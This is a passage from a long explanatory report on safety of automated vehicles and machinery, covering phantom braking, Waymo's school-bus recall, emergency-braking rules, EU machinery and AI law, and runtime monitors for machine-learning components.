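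A driver would feel the same braking whether the cause was a wrong radar position or a neural network that mistook a shadow for a car. None of these four cases shows that a learned component was responsible, and only Paccar's gives a reason to think that one wasn't.

### Driverless cars that stop without a visible reason

A driverless car has no driver to override or complain about needless braking, so researchers have turned to crash records. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, studied driverless cars in California to find where the technology needs improvement. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that she found the cars had problems with phantom braking and with handling the way humans drive. She linked these problems to a relatively high number of crashes, some of which may have been avoidable. She has since said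 that phantom braking in trucks especially worries her.

Crash records are useful because they link braking to harm. But they leave out every needless stop where the driver behind stopped in time, so they can't show how often driverless cars brake for nothing. They also make it hard to tell whether a car braked for a real hazard. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and back again, braking for her is reasonable, but the driver who runs into the car from behind may see no reason for the stop.

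California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report any collision that causes damage or injury, while people often leave small bumps unreported. This difference can make autonomous cars look worse than they are in comparisons with human drivers. Phantom braking is still a cause of crashes, though, and better software might prevent the rear-end collisions that follow a needless stop.

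### Driving on past a school bus

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began to break this rule repeatedly, often after slowing or stopping for the bus.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. A software feature keeps the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A new release, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After this change, a car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

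The car had detected the bus but still missed the hazard, so a monitor that checked only for detection would have raised no alarm. The feature had worked acceptably until another part of the software changed. Waymo didn't specify in its notice whether the new prediction method is a learned model, so the case is evidence about the danger of updates in general, not about neural networks in particular.

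The first known event took place on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a correction. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

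The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by late November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates. Some of those five could have involved cars that hadn't yet received the correction, but the district told CBS News that the 20th citation came after the update was complete (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January.

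At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause, the remote agent's wrong answer in January 2026 described earlier. Correcting the car's priorities could not prevent that mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations doesn't necessarily mean there were no violations, because schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires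 somebody to record and report the violation.

Most of the counted incidents came after the correction, but that doesn't prove it failed, because the periods before and after it differed in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before and 60 in the 50 weeks after. Most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly number fell from 4.4 to 1.2. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Whatever the rate, the incidents after November 2025 show that the correction didn't end the violations.

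Waymo could also have avoided the danger by not driving near schools at certain times. The Austin district asked it to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, a district spokesman told CBS News. In 2026, however, after problems around construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to an NHTSA recall notice (2026). Such a restriction makes the service less available, but it protects people before the engineers know what went wrong.

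### Misses after a correct detection, and misses by a monitor

Waymo issued another recall, covering 3,791 vehicles, because after detecting a flooded lane they might slow down instead of stopping, and could then drive into deep water (NHTSA, 2026).

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has a monitor that is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has made the system's view unreliable and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into collisions in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the alleged problem was that the monitor failed to detect the poor view and warn the driver properly. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars, and its first stage ended in March 2026.

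Companies' crash reports prompted that investigation, whereas drivers' complaints prompted the one into false braking. A driver notices when a car brakes for nothing, but may not notice when a monitor gives no warning in fog if the road happens to be clear. Misses therefore tend to be discovered only through a crash, a near miss or, as with the school buses, a recording from someone else's camera.

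### The American emergency braking rule

Carmakers could reduce missed hazards by making automatic brakes more sensitive, but this would cause more false braking, so regulators have to limit both errors. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, tries to do this. It requires all new light vehicles to have collision warnings and automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirmed these requirements when it amended the details that November. A car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and must detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark.

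The rule has two tests for false activation, both at 80 kilometres an hour. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks. The plate reflects radar strongly but is safe to cross. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more in either test, so a car can brake slightly for the plate and still pass.

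These tests check for well-known weaknesses. The one with parked cars might reveal a fault like Paccar's, although the rule doesn't apply to heavy trucks. But two scenes can't represent the variety of real roads. In comments to the regulator, truck drivers said that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a bend had triggered false braking. A system could brake hard for the shadow and the guardrails and still pass the tests. The tests also can't measure a low rate of false alarms. If a car brakes needlessly once in 5,000 hours of ordinary driving, a few runs on a test track are very unlikely to show it.

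The rule was originally due to apply from 1 September 2029. A lawsuit and a freeze on regulation under the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether, or in what form, it would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In November 2026, NHTSA moved the date to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers.

NHTSA's main reason for the extra time, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, was that the technology had developed more slowly than expected, so it was uncertain whether all new cars could comply in time. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, can't sell a model they can't certify, and make design decisions years before a car goes on sale. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the extra time would help make the systems reliable and trusted. False alarms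 matter to both reliability and trust, but the reasons quoted in *Land Line* concern compliance and don't include a measured rate of false braking.

Almost all new light vehicles already have emergency braking, so the delay only postpones the stricter performance requirements, including those for pedestrians at night. The harm from the delay is therefore the number of crashes that the better systems would have prevented between 2029 and 2031, minus any that their additional false alarms would have caused. A separate plan to require emergency braking on heavy trucks has also stalled. Lewie Pugh of the truck drivers' association told a House committee in 2024 that a system that works on a car may not suit a truck, because stopping a tanker full of liquid is very different from stopping a trailer of paper towels.

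### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

The benefits of emergency braking are much better documented than its false alarms. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the technology. Cars with both collision warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and had 56% lower rates of such crashes with injuries. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA that pools crash data found reductions in such crashes of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

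Cicchino also found that cars with both systems were hit from behind 20% more often. False braking could explain part of this, but so could correct braking that was too sudden for the driver behind. The increase is smaller than the benefit. Suppose that, without the technology, a group of cars would run into others 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. The technology would prevent 50 of the crashes into other cars and add 20 from behind, leaving 30 fewer crashes overall.

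For pedestrians, the benefit is smaller and depends on lighting. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced the risk of hitting a pedestrian by about a quarter, but she found no evidence that it helped on dark roads without street lighting. A more sensitive system might help there, but it might also brake for more shadows, so the rule needs both its night-time detection requirement and its limits on false activation.

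Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 of the 295,125 Honda cars would run into another vehicle each year without emergency braking, and that the technology prevents half of these crashes. The fleet would then avoid about 740 crashes a year. Drivers reported three crashes from false braking over several years. Even if they reported only one in 50, the total would be 150, still far fewer than the crashes avoided.

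This comparison has little relevance to the Tesla owners' complaints, which were about cruise control. Emergency braking still works on those cars when cruise control is off, so its benefits can't offset false braking by a separate convenience feature. The balance could also be quite different for trucks. A loaded truck that stops for no reason in a traffic lane endangers the people behind it more than a car that briefly slows down does, and studies of cars don't measure how many crashes a truck's system prevents.

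### What complaints cannot show

Complaints give a poor estimate of the number of false alarms and no estimate of the number of safe cases, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate.

Most drivers never write to a regulator. In the Tesla investigation, the company's own records held about 22 times as many reports as NHTSA had received directly. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by 16 February 2022, when the investigation opened, and NHTSA found that they tended to arrive around recalls, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. A rise in complaints may therefore mean that more cars are braking falsely, or only that more drivers know where to complain.

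A bigger problem is the missing figure for hours driven with cruise control on. Suppose each of the 695,000 Teslas drove 50 such hours in the first half of 2026, or almost 35 million hours in total. One false braking event per 1,000 hours would then mean nearly 35,000 events, while one per million hours would mean about 35. Either rate could produce three complaints, depending on how many drivers reported the events.

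For the same reason, complaints can't be used to rank carmakers by how often their cars brake falsely per hour of use. Tesla's case has about 37 reports per 1,000 cars and Honda's has fewer than 2, but the Tesla reports concern different features, attracted more publicity and include many that Tesla collected itself.

Even a known mileage may be the wrong measure of exposure. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault amount to about one per 1.5 million miles driven while the faulty software was in wide use. Most of those miles had no school bus in sight, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars broke the law when they met a stopped bus. They would have done so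 in 1% of encounters if they met a stopped bus 1,200 times, but in 10% if they met one 120 times.

The companies are in a better position to work this out. A car's computer can log each time the car brakes by itself, how long each system was active and what the cameras recorded, and engineers can check a random sample of the braking events. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in October 2025, less than two months before the company filed its recall, because they noticed in their own data that it was happening more often.

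## Machinery in mines, farms, building sites and warehouses

A company that runs a mine or a warehouse controls its surroundings far more than one that runs taxis. It can fence off an area, train everyone who enters and make them wear radio tags. But its machines work in dust and mud, on ground that changes from week to week, and often within arm's reach of people.

### How work sites differ from roads

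Controlled access keeps out many of the surprises found on public roads. Radio tags let a machine detect people in thick dust or behind a stack of boxes, where a camera can't see them. Both measures can be bypassed, for example by a visitor without a tag or a driver who takes the wrong gate. Access is much harder to control on some sites than on others. Public footpaths cross many farms, and new subcontractors may arrive on a building site every day.

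On farms, a tractor has to drive into plants that a laser scanner registers as obstacles, and the same plants can hide a crouching person. If the tractor stopped for every obstacle the scanner registered, it might never enter the field. Mud can also cover a camera or scanner within minutes, so the machine has to detect when its view has become unreliable.

Slopes and loads change how quickly a machine can stop. A truck that brakes at 2 metres per second squared on level ground takes 25 metres to stop from 10 metres a second, not counting its reaction time. On a ramp that drops one metre in ten, gravity cancels about half of that braking, so the truck needs about 50 metres. Braking hard in a forklift with a raised load can tip it over or throw the load off.

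Distance alone doesn't show whether a person near a machine is in danger. On a road, a pedestrian less than a metre from a moving car usually is, but warehouse staff may work that close to slow machines all day, and a carpenter's hands are routinely a few centimetres from a saw blade. A monitor that relied only on distance would raise alarms constantly.

### Layers of protection

Engineers protect people around these machines with several layers of safeguards, most of which don't use machine learning. The table shows a typical arrangement, though details vary by manufacturer and site.

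| Layer | Haul truck | Warehouse robot or driverless forklift | Driverless tractor | Usually learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people away | Gates and entry permits | Marked aisles, fences around fast machines | Field boundaries, warning signs | No |
| Assign routes | Central traffic control | Fleet software | Path set by satellite positioning | Rarely |
| Recognise objects | Lidar, radar, cameras | Cameras, lidar | Mostly cameras | Often |
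| Stop for anything too close | Distance rule | Safety laser scanner | Contact or distance sensor, if fitted | No |
| Let a person stop it | Radio stop | Buttons on the machine | Radio stop | No |

The layers depend on one another. Gates and traffic control provide most of the protection around haul trucks that only follow satellite waypoints. If a mine then installs a learned detector and lets staffed vehicles drive among the trucks, the detector has to prevent collisions that the gates used to prevent, so the mine may become more productive without becoming safer.

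Tractors are the hardest case in the table, because their outer layer is weak and a simple distance rule helps little in a tall crop. They therefore rely more on the learned layer than warehouse robots do, since a laser scanner can stop a slow robot for anything in its way.

Accident records can reveal when these layers fail, but they contain little information about false alarms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, lists the evidence that the European Commission must consider when it decides which machines need the strictest checks. This includes past harm, safety defects, known accidents and serious "close calls", and member states must supply the data every five years. The list doesn't mention needless stops or lost production, although the Commission can consider other relevant information. Drivers' complaints about phantom braking have the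 opposite bias, since they include many false alarms and few misses. A company's production logs may record the false alarms that accident records omit, such as the nearly 200 dust stops a day that Caterpillar's consultant recalled.

### The case for keeping AI outside the safety function

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that engineers should first look for a design in which nobody's safety depends on the AI. Software that performs a safety function needs strong evidence that it works, and testing alone can't provide enough. Engineers therefore have to restrict the AI to types they can analyse, control what it learns, or check its outputs against rules. Each restriction can remove some of the ability that made the AI attractive. For example, a monitor that rejects every output it can't approve will also reject some that are better than a conventional controller's.

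Their alternative is a conventional safety layer, like the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement leaves its permitted range. In their main example, a car uses AI for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings, while simpler technology keeps it in its lane and prevents collisions. A cable under the road could guide the car, and basic rules could trigger braking when lidar or radar detects an obstacle. Cable guidance is easier to install in a warehouse, where the owner can lay cable along a few aisles, than on public roads, where laying it under every road would be a huge undertaking.

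They describe two ways to add AI to an existing machine:

- If the machine already has an independent safety function, engineers leave it in place. A monitor watches the state of the machine and decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old controller is in charge. Engineers then have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.
- If the old controller was itself responsible for safety, it becomes the fallback, as in the Simplex architecture described earlier. Engineers must show that the monitor hands control back in time, that the old controller can then avoid the danger, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop it from doing so.

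Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first arrangement. The second works only if the machine's state changes slowly enough to allow the switch. Both arrangements treat the AI as a black box, so in principle the AI could keep learning while the machine works.

In the first arrangement, a bad decision by the AI should trigger the safety layer and stop the machine. Winther and Fredriksen call this mainly a reliability problem, which needs less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot that can safely stand still, but less reasonable for a truck that gets stuck or a forklift that drops its load when it brakes.

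The AI can also increase danger by causing more emergencies for the safety layer to handle. Suppose the layer fails once in every 10,000 emergencies. If the old controller causes one emergency a year, the layer fails once in 10,000 years on average, but if the AI causes one a week, it fails about once in 190 years. The monitor in the first arrangement is meant to prevent this by returning control to the old controller before an emergency develops, so safety still depends on how well the monitor works.

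### The case for letting AI perform it

Some hazards have no adequate conventional safeguard. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, cite monitoring the danger zone of a circular saw, guiding vehicles through factories and running autonomous construction machines. Companies already use some of these applications as assistance functions. Wolny and colleagues expect that the applications could eventually become safety functions and might allow kinds of production that traditional protective measures rule out.

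They recommend a safety case, which breaks the claim that a machine is safe into smaller claims, each supported by evidence and explicit assumptions. They found that researchers broadly agree this is the best available method for AI, but also cite a warning that there is little empirical evidence of its value. They don't claim that the evidence is ready, and when they wrote, nobody had published a detailed safety case for AI in machinery.

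Such arguments can also be circular. A claim that a detector is "sufficiently" safe may rest on claims that its training data has "sufficient" quality and that the trained model is "sufficiently" correct. But how good the data has to be depends on how many errors the model may make, so engineers can't settle one claim without the other. Wolny and colleagues suggest starting with a few machines under human supervision, then adding machines and reducing supervision as field data confirms the assumptions.

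Existing machinery standards fit this work poorly. ISO 12100 describes how to identify hazards and reduce risk, while ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 cover the reliability of control systems. One common target in ISO 13849 is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. A neural network can miss a person in a rain cape when no part is broken, so the miss isn't counted.

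The standards deal with design errors through rules for developing and testing software. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, published in the journal of Germany's accident insurers, Beckers (2025) writes that these methods apply to AI only to a limited extent. He considers it a major problem that an AI system's reasoning is often unclear. The first international document on the subject, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in 2024. Wolny and colleagues note that neither it nor its planned successor uses safety cases, unlike the road-vehicle standards UL 4600 and ISO PAS 8800.

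AI can also affect the conventional layer, because, as Beckers points out, engineers may use chatbots to write ordinary safety software. The standards require qualified development tools, and it is hard to show that a chatbot qualifies.

Beckers recommends using AI as an assistance function for now, as an intermediate solution. German test bodies have written rules for these functions in GS-BAU-70. An assistance function formally contributes nothing to the required risk reduction, so a company can add it only to protection that is adequate without it. The function must not create new hazards, and its limits must be disclosed.

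The choice between these positions determines whether a company may remove a conventional guard because the AI is there. Suppose a guard prevents 90% of injuries and an AI detector prevents 99%, and their failures are independent. Together they prevent 99.9%. Replacing the guard with the detector would reduce injuries, but it would allow ten times as many as using both.

### A person near a forklift

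A driverless forklift suits the first position well. A safety laser scanner stops it for anything too close, and a learned detector helps it slow down early for people so that the scanner rarely has to act. Engineers can shrink the scanner's stopping zone at low speed so that it doesn't also stop the forklift in front of every pallet it needs to lift. With the one-second reaction time and the braking used earlier for a forklift, it needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres a second, but less than 60 centimetres from half a metre a second. It can therefore creep up to the pallet, although this takes longer.

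A forklift with a driver is a harder case. The driver constantly steers close to racks and pallets at speed, so a scanner that braked for every obstacle would make the machine almost unusable. A learned detector could brake only for people. Radio tags could do the same without machine learning, and would work even when a person is hidden behind boxes, but they protect only people who wear them. A site with strict access control can require everyone to wear one, which weakens the claim that no conventional sensor can distinguish people from other obstacles.

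In Social Europe in August 2026, representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described a hypothetical incident with such a forklift. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to recognise him and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. The driver was still watching the aisle, as a company should be able to expect if the AI is only an assistance function.

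Drivers may watch less carefully once they trust the system. Suppose a driver overlooks one person in 1,000 and the AI brakes for 95% of those people. The driver would have to become 20 times as likely to overlook someone before the AI's benefit disappeared. But if the AI recognises only half of the people who step out from behind boxes, the benefit disappears once the driver is twice as likely to overlook them. Beckers warns that public ideas about AI can shape what users expect from it, which is one reason he demands that the system make its limits clear.

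### A hand near a saw

The saw is the best argument for the second position. A light curtain can't distinguish a hand from a plank, and the plank has to reach the blade. Some saws have a conventional sensor that detects skin electrically and stops the blade within milliseconds, but only on contact. A camera with a learned detector could react before the hand touches the blade.

A system that stops a saw blade before it cuts a hand would have to be very fast. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers the last 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second captures only one or two images in that time, so the system can't wait to confirm the danger in three images in a row, and the blade also takes time to stop. A danger zone of 30 centimetres gives the system 150 milliseconds, but a carpenter's hands are often that close during a normal cut, so false alarms become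 more likely.

Winther and Fredriksen's designs are of little use here. The AI doesn't control the saw, so there is no old controller to return control to, and the AI's entire task is to detect the hand. Under their approach, the detector can only supplement a guard that is already adequate.

False alarms do little harm compared with a hand injury. Suppose a carpenter makes 110,000 cuts a year and would touch the blade once. If the detector wrongly stops the saw on 1% of cuts, it causes 1,100 needless stops for each injury it could prevent. At a minute each, these stops take about 18 hours a year. But the carpenter is interrupted about five times a day and may want to switch the detector off, which makes it even more important to keep the guard in place.

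### Third-party checks and "self-evolving behaviour"

According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers forklifts, saws, mobile robots and haul trucks that aren't approved as road vehicles. It largely excludes farm tractors, which have their own law, but covers machinery mounted on them, so a driverless tractor and its sprayer can fall under different laws.

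Manufacturers can check most machines against the safety requirements themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components that use it and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in to perform a safety function. In those machines, only the built-in system needs the independent assessment.

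A learned route planner that works behind a laser scanner doesn't normally perform a safety function, so these two categories shouldn't cover it. The first design position therefore has a legal advantage as well as a technical one. DGUV Test, the certification system of Germany's accident insurers, similarly holds that continuously learning systems must not dangerously influence safety functions.

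The dispute is about whether "self-evolving", which the regulation doesn't define, covers learned safety functions that no longer change. Most models stop learning before they go into a machine. Wolny and colleagues apply the term only to systems that continue to learn in use. Intertek (2025) applies it to every model that acquired its behaviour through training, even if its parameters are now fixed. Intertek sells certification and would gain business from this broader reading.

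The wording favours the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning" if it covered every trained model. The purpose of the list gives some support to the broad reading. The regulation reserves this strictest group for machines with a serious potential risk that also meet another condition, such as a lack of agreed standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both conditions apply to a frozen neural network. The narrow reading would also leave the categories nearly empty, since few companies would let a safety function keep learning while people work beside it.

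For a person detector, the dispute may make little difference at first. The regulation has a second list of products, which includes protective devices that detect people. Wolny and colleagues explain that such a device may need an independent assessment if it is not covered by a harmonised standard, a European standard that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Fraunhofer IPA's *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026), which reports on legal and technical advice to 15 companies, confirms that more AI systems are going to outside assessors because standards are missing. Both readings can therefore lead to an independent check today. Once a suitable standard exists, only the narrow reading would let the maker of a frozen detector assess its own product.

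Fraunhofer IPA also reports that many experts want the term clarified, but official guidance is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, as of 11 November 2026, ten weeks before the regulation applies, the Commission had released four chapters of its own guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editors hadn't fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions and were still working on the one about autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding. The Commission can also change the list of categories itself, which would settle the question more firmly.

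### Updates after the machine is sold

A frozen model can still change when a company installs a new version. The Machinery Regulation deals with this through its definition of a substantial modification, which can be physical or digital. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
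- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. Suppose a warehouse retrains its forklifts' detector on pictures of its own staff, and the new version misses so many people in dark clothing that the forklifts need an extra scanner connected to their safety controls. If the manufacturer didn't plan for the retraining, the warehouse has probably made a substantial modification. If the manufacturer had sent out the same faulty version as part of a planned update programme, the update would not count as a substantial modification, but the manufacturer would remain responsible for its product.

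The last condition can also exclude updates that increase risk. An update may make a detector worse, but engineers can fix it by reinstalling the old version. The machine doesn't need a new guard, so on a literal reading the change isn't substantial. The definition was evidently written for physical alterations, and it isn't a reliable test of whether a retrained model needs new safety evidence.

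### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, covering risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo independent assessment. When Wolny and colleagues wrote, makers of machines with such components expected to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

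On 27 July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the duties above and those on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Such logs could provide the record that was missing in the ETUC's forklift story.

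The AI Act's test for high-risk systems still applies and determines which machines the new requirements will cover. That test depends on whether a machine needs an independent assessment, so the argument about "self-evolving" also matters for these future rules.

Industry argued that machinery already had strict safety rules, and that a second set would duplicate work and raise costs. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in principle, a manufacturer no longer has to assess an AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. But the old arrangement may not have required two assessments. Beckers, writing before the change, says that manufacturers would have had to consider the AI Act's requirements as part of the machinery assessment. The Omnibus's preamble is inconsistent on this point. One passage describes the AI Act as adding to product laws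 without duplicating them, and another gives possible overlaps as a reason for moving machinery. The duplication therefore probably involved paperwork, standards and conflicting interpretations more than a second certificate.

The European Parliament wanted to exempt all twelve product sectors, according to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied for the change, but most member states initially had little sympathy for it, and only machinery left the direct regime. Caroli lists several objections to the wider plan, including that it would make rules inconsistent between sectors and create more work for already busy standards bodies. The Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026).

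The ETUC objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection until the Commission acts, and that the replacement may be weaker. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but the ETUC argues that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. It also fears that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component until it no longer covers systems such as AI-assisted braking. The current definition seems to cover them, because it includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people.

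Removing machinery from the direct rules created only part of the gap. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products had not yet begun to apply. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them for the other product sectors too, to 2 August 2028, which is also the Commission's deadline for machinery. The general safety requirements for machinery apply throughout, so a manufacturer still can't legally sell an unsafe forklift whose brake uses AI.

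Machinery will differ from the other sectors mainly if the Commission is late. The AI Act's duties start automatically on that date for the other sectors, but for machinery they start only once the Commission has adopted its own act. The Parliament or the member states' governments can block that act within two months, or four if they extend the period.

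## What retraining costs, and what can replace it

A model with fixed parameters repeats its mistakes until engineers install a new version. Suppose a mine opens a road through drier rock, and its haul trucks begin to stop for dust again. To correct this by retraining the detector, the engineers have to:

1. Notice that the stops have increased, and find out why.
2. Collect images from the new road and label them.
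3. Train the detector on them.
4. Test whether the new version ignores the dust, and whether it still detects everything the old one did.
5. Rebuild the monitor, which they designed around the old version.
6. Revise the safety case.
7. Install the new version, ideally on a few trucks first.
8. Watch those trucks for new mistakes.

Sometimes the engineers can skip most of this. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues propose that people who know the safety case assess each change before anyone retrains a model. They may find that they can update the safety case with a restriction, such as keeping the trucks off the new road on dry days, and leave the model unchanged.

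### Noticing a change without knowing the right answers

A truck at work doesn't have the correct answers to compare its model's answers with, so engineers can't directly measure whether the model has got worse. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, explain that engineers watch for two changes instead. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and label drift is a change in the mix of answers the model gives. If a detector reports twice as many people as it did last month, the site may be busier, or the detector may be mistaking dust for people. Neither measure helps when the correct answer changes but the images don't, as when a building site gives its orange cones a new meaning.

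Picardi and colleagues suggest other indirect evidence of errors. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its satellite position puts it on a British motorway has probably misread something. A rise in emergency stops also shows that something is wrong, but doesn't identify the problem.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, get round the missing answers by creating bad conditions before the machine goes to work. Their example is a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. They built its monitor in seven steps:

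1. Choose conditions that are likely to cause errors, and formulas that imitate them. They chose haze and blur. Haze of strength *ε* changes each pixel from *x* to (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*, where *C* is the colour of the haze.
2. Apply five levels of each, including none, to 4,110 labelled images in every combination. This gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in all.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on each dataset.
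4. Sort the datasets by accuracy. At 70% or more the car drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person.
5. Split the images into a training set and a test set.
6. Train a second network to tell which of the three groups an image belongs to.
7. Test this second network, which is the monitor.

Nobody has to label the degraded images, because haze doesn't change the number on a sign. On the road, the monitor needs only the camera image.

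The sign reader read 98% of the clear images correctly. Of the 25 datasets, 15 fell into the normal group, seven into the limited-speed group and three into the stopping group. The monitor picked the right group for 92% of its test images, while always picking "normal" would have scored 60%. Its accuracy would probably be lower on real roads, because the test images had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training images, and versions of the same picture could appear in both sets. Real dust also doesn't cover an image evenly.

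The monitor estimates how accurate the sign reader usually is in such conditions, but it can't determine whether a particular reading is correct. Even in the normal group, up to 30% of readings could be wrong. Vardal and colleagues add that changing the 70% and 40% limits could cause more misses or more false warnings.

### The cost of the computation

Running a network once on an image is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass and an update of the parameters, as *Pagoda* (2025) explains. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because for every layer it calculates how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. Training on an image therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass.

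Suppose a detector needs 10 billion operations for a forward pass, and engineers train it on a million images, going through them 50 times:

3 × 10 billion × 1 million × 50 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

A vehicle computer that sustains 10 trillion operations a second needs about 42 hours for this training, while a data-centre processor that sustains 200 trillion needs about 2 hours. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a rental price of $0.93 an hour for one data-centre processor. At that price the training costs about $2, and 100 trial runs would cost about $200.

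If a larger model needs a thousand times as many operations per image, the same training takes about 2,100 hours and costs $1,900 in the data centre, and would take nearly five years on the vehicle.

### Training on the machine itself

*Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices for Training Deep Learning* (2025) lists privacy and limited bandwidth to data centres among the reasons to train where the data is. A million images of half a megabyte each would take 11 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, and a remote mine may have a slower link. But a model trained only on board one truck learns only from that truck's images, and nobody on board can label them.

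Training also competes for computing time with the tasks that keep the truck safe. In *Fulcrum*, Prashanthi S. K., Taluri and colleagues (2025) measured this on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for machines such as robots. They trained an image model while the computer was also using one to process new images. When the graphics chip handled the scheduling, more than a quarter of the results often came too late, and in some set-ups more than half did.

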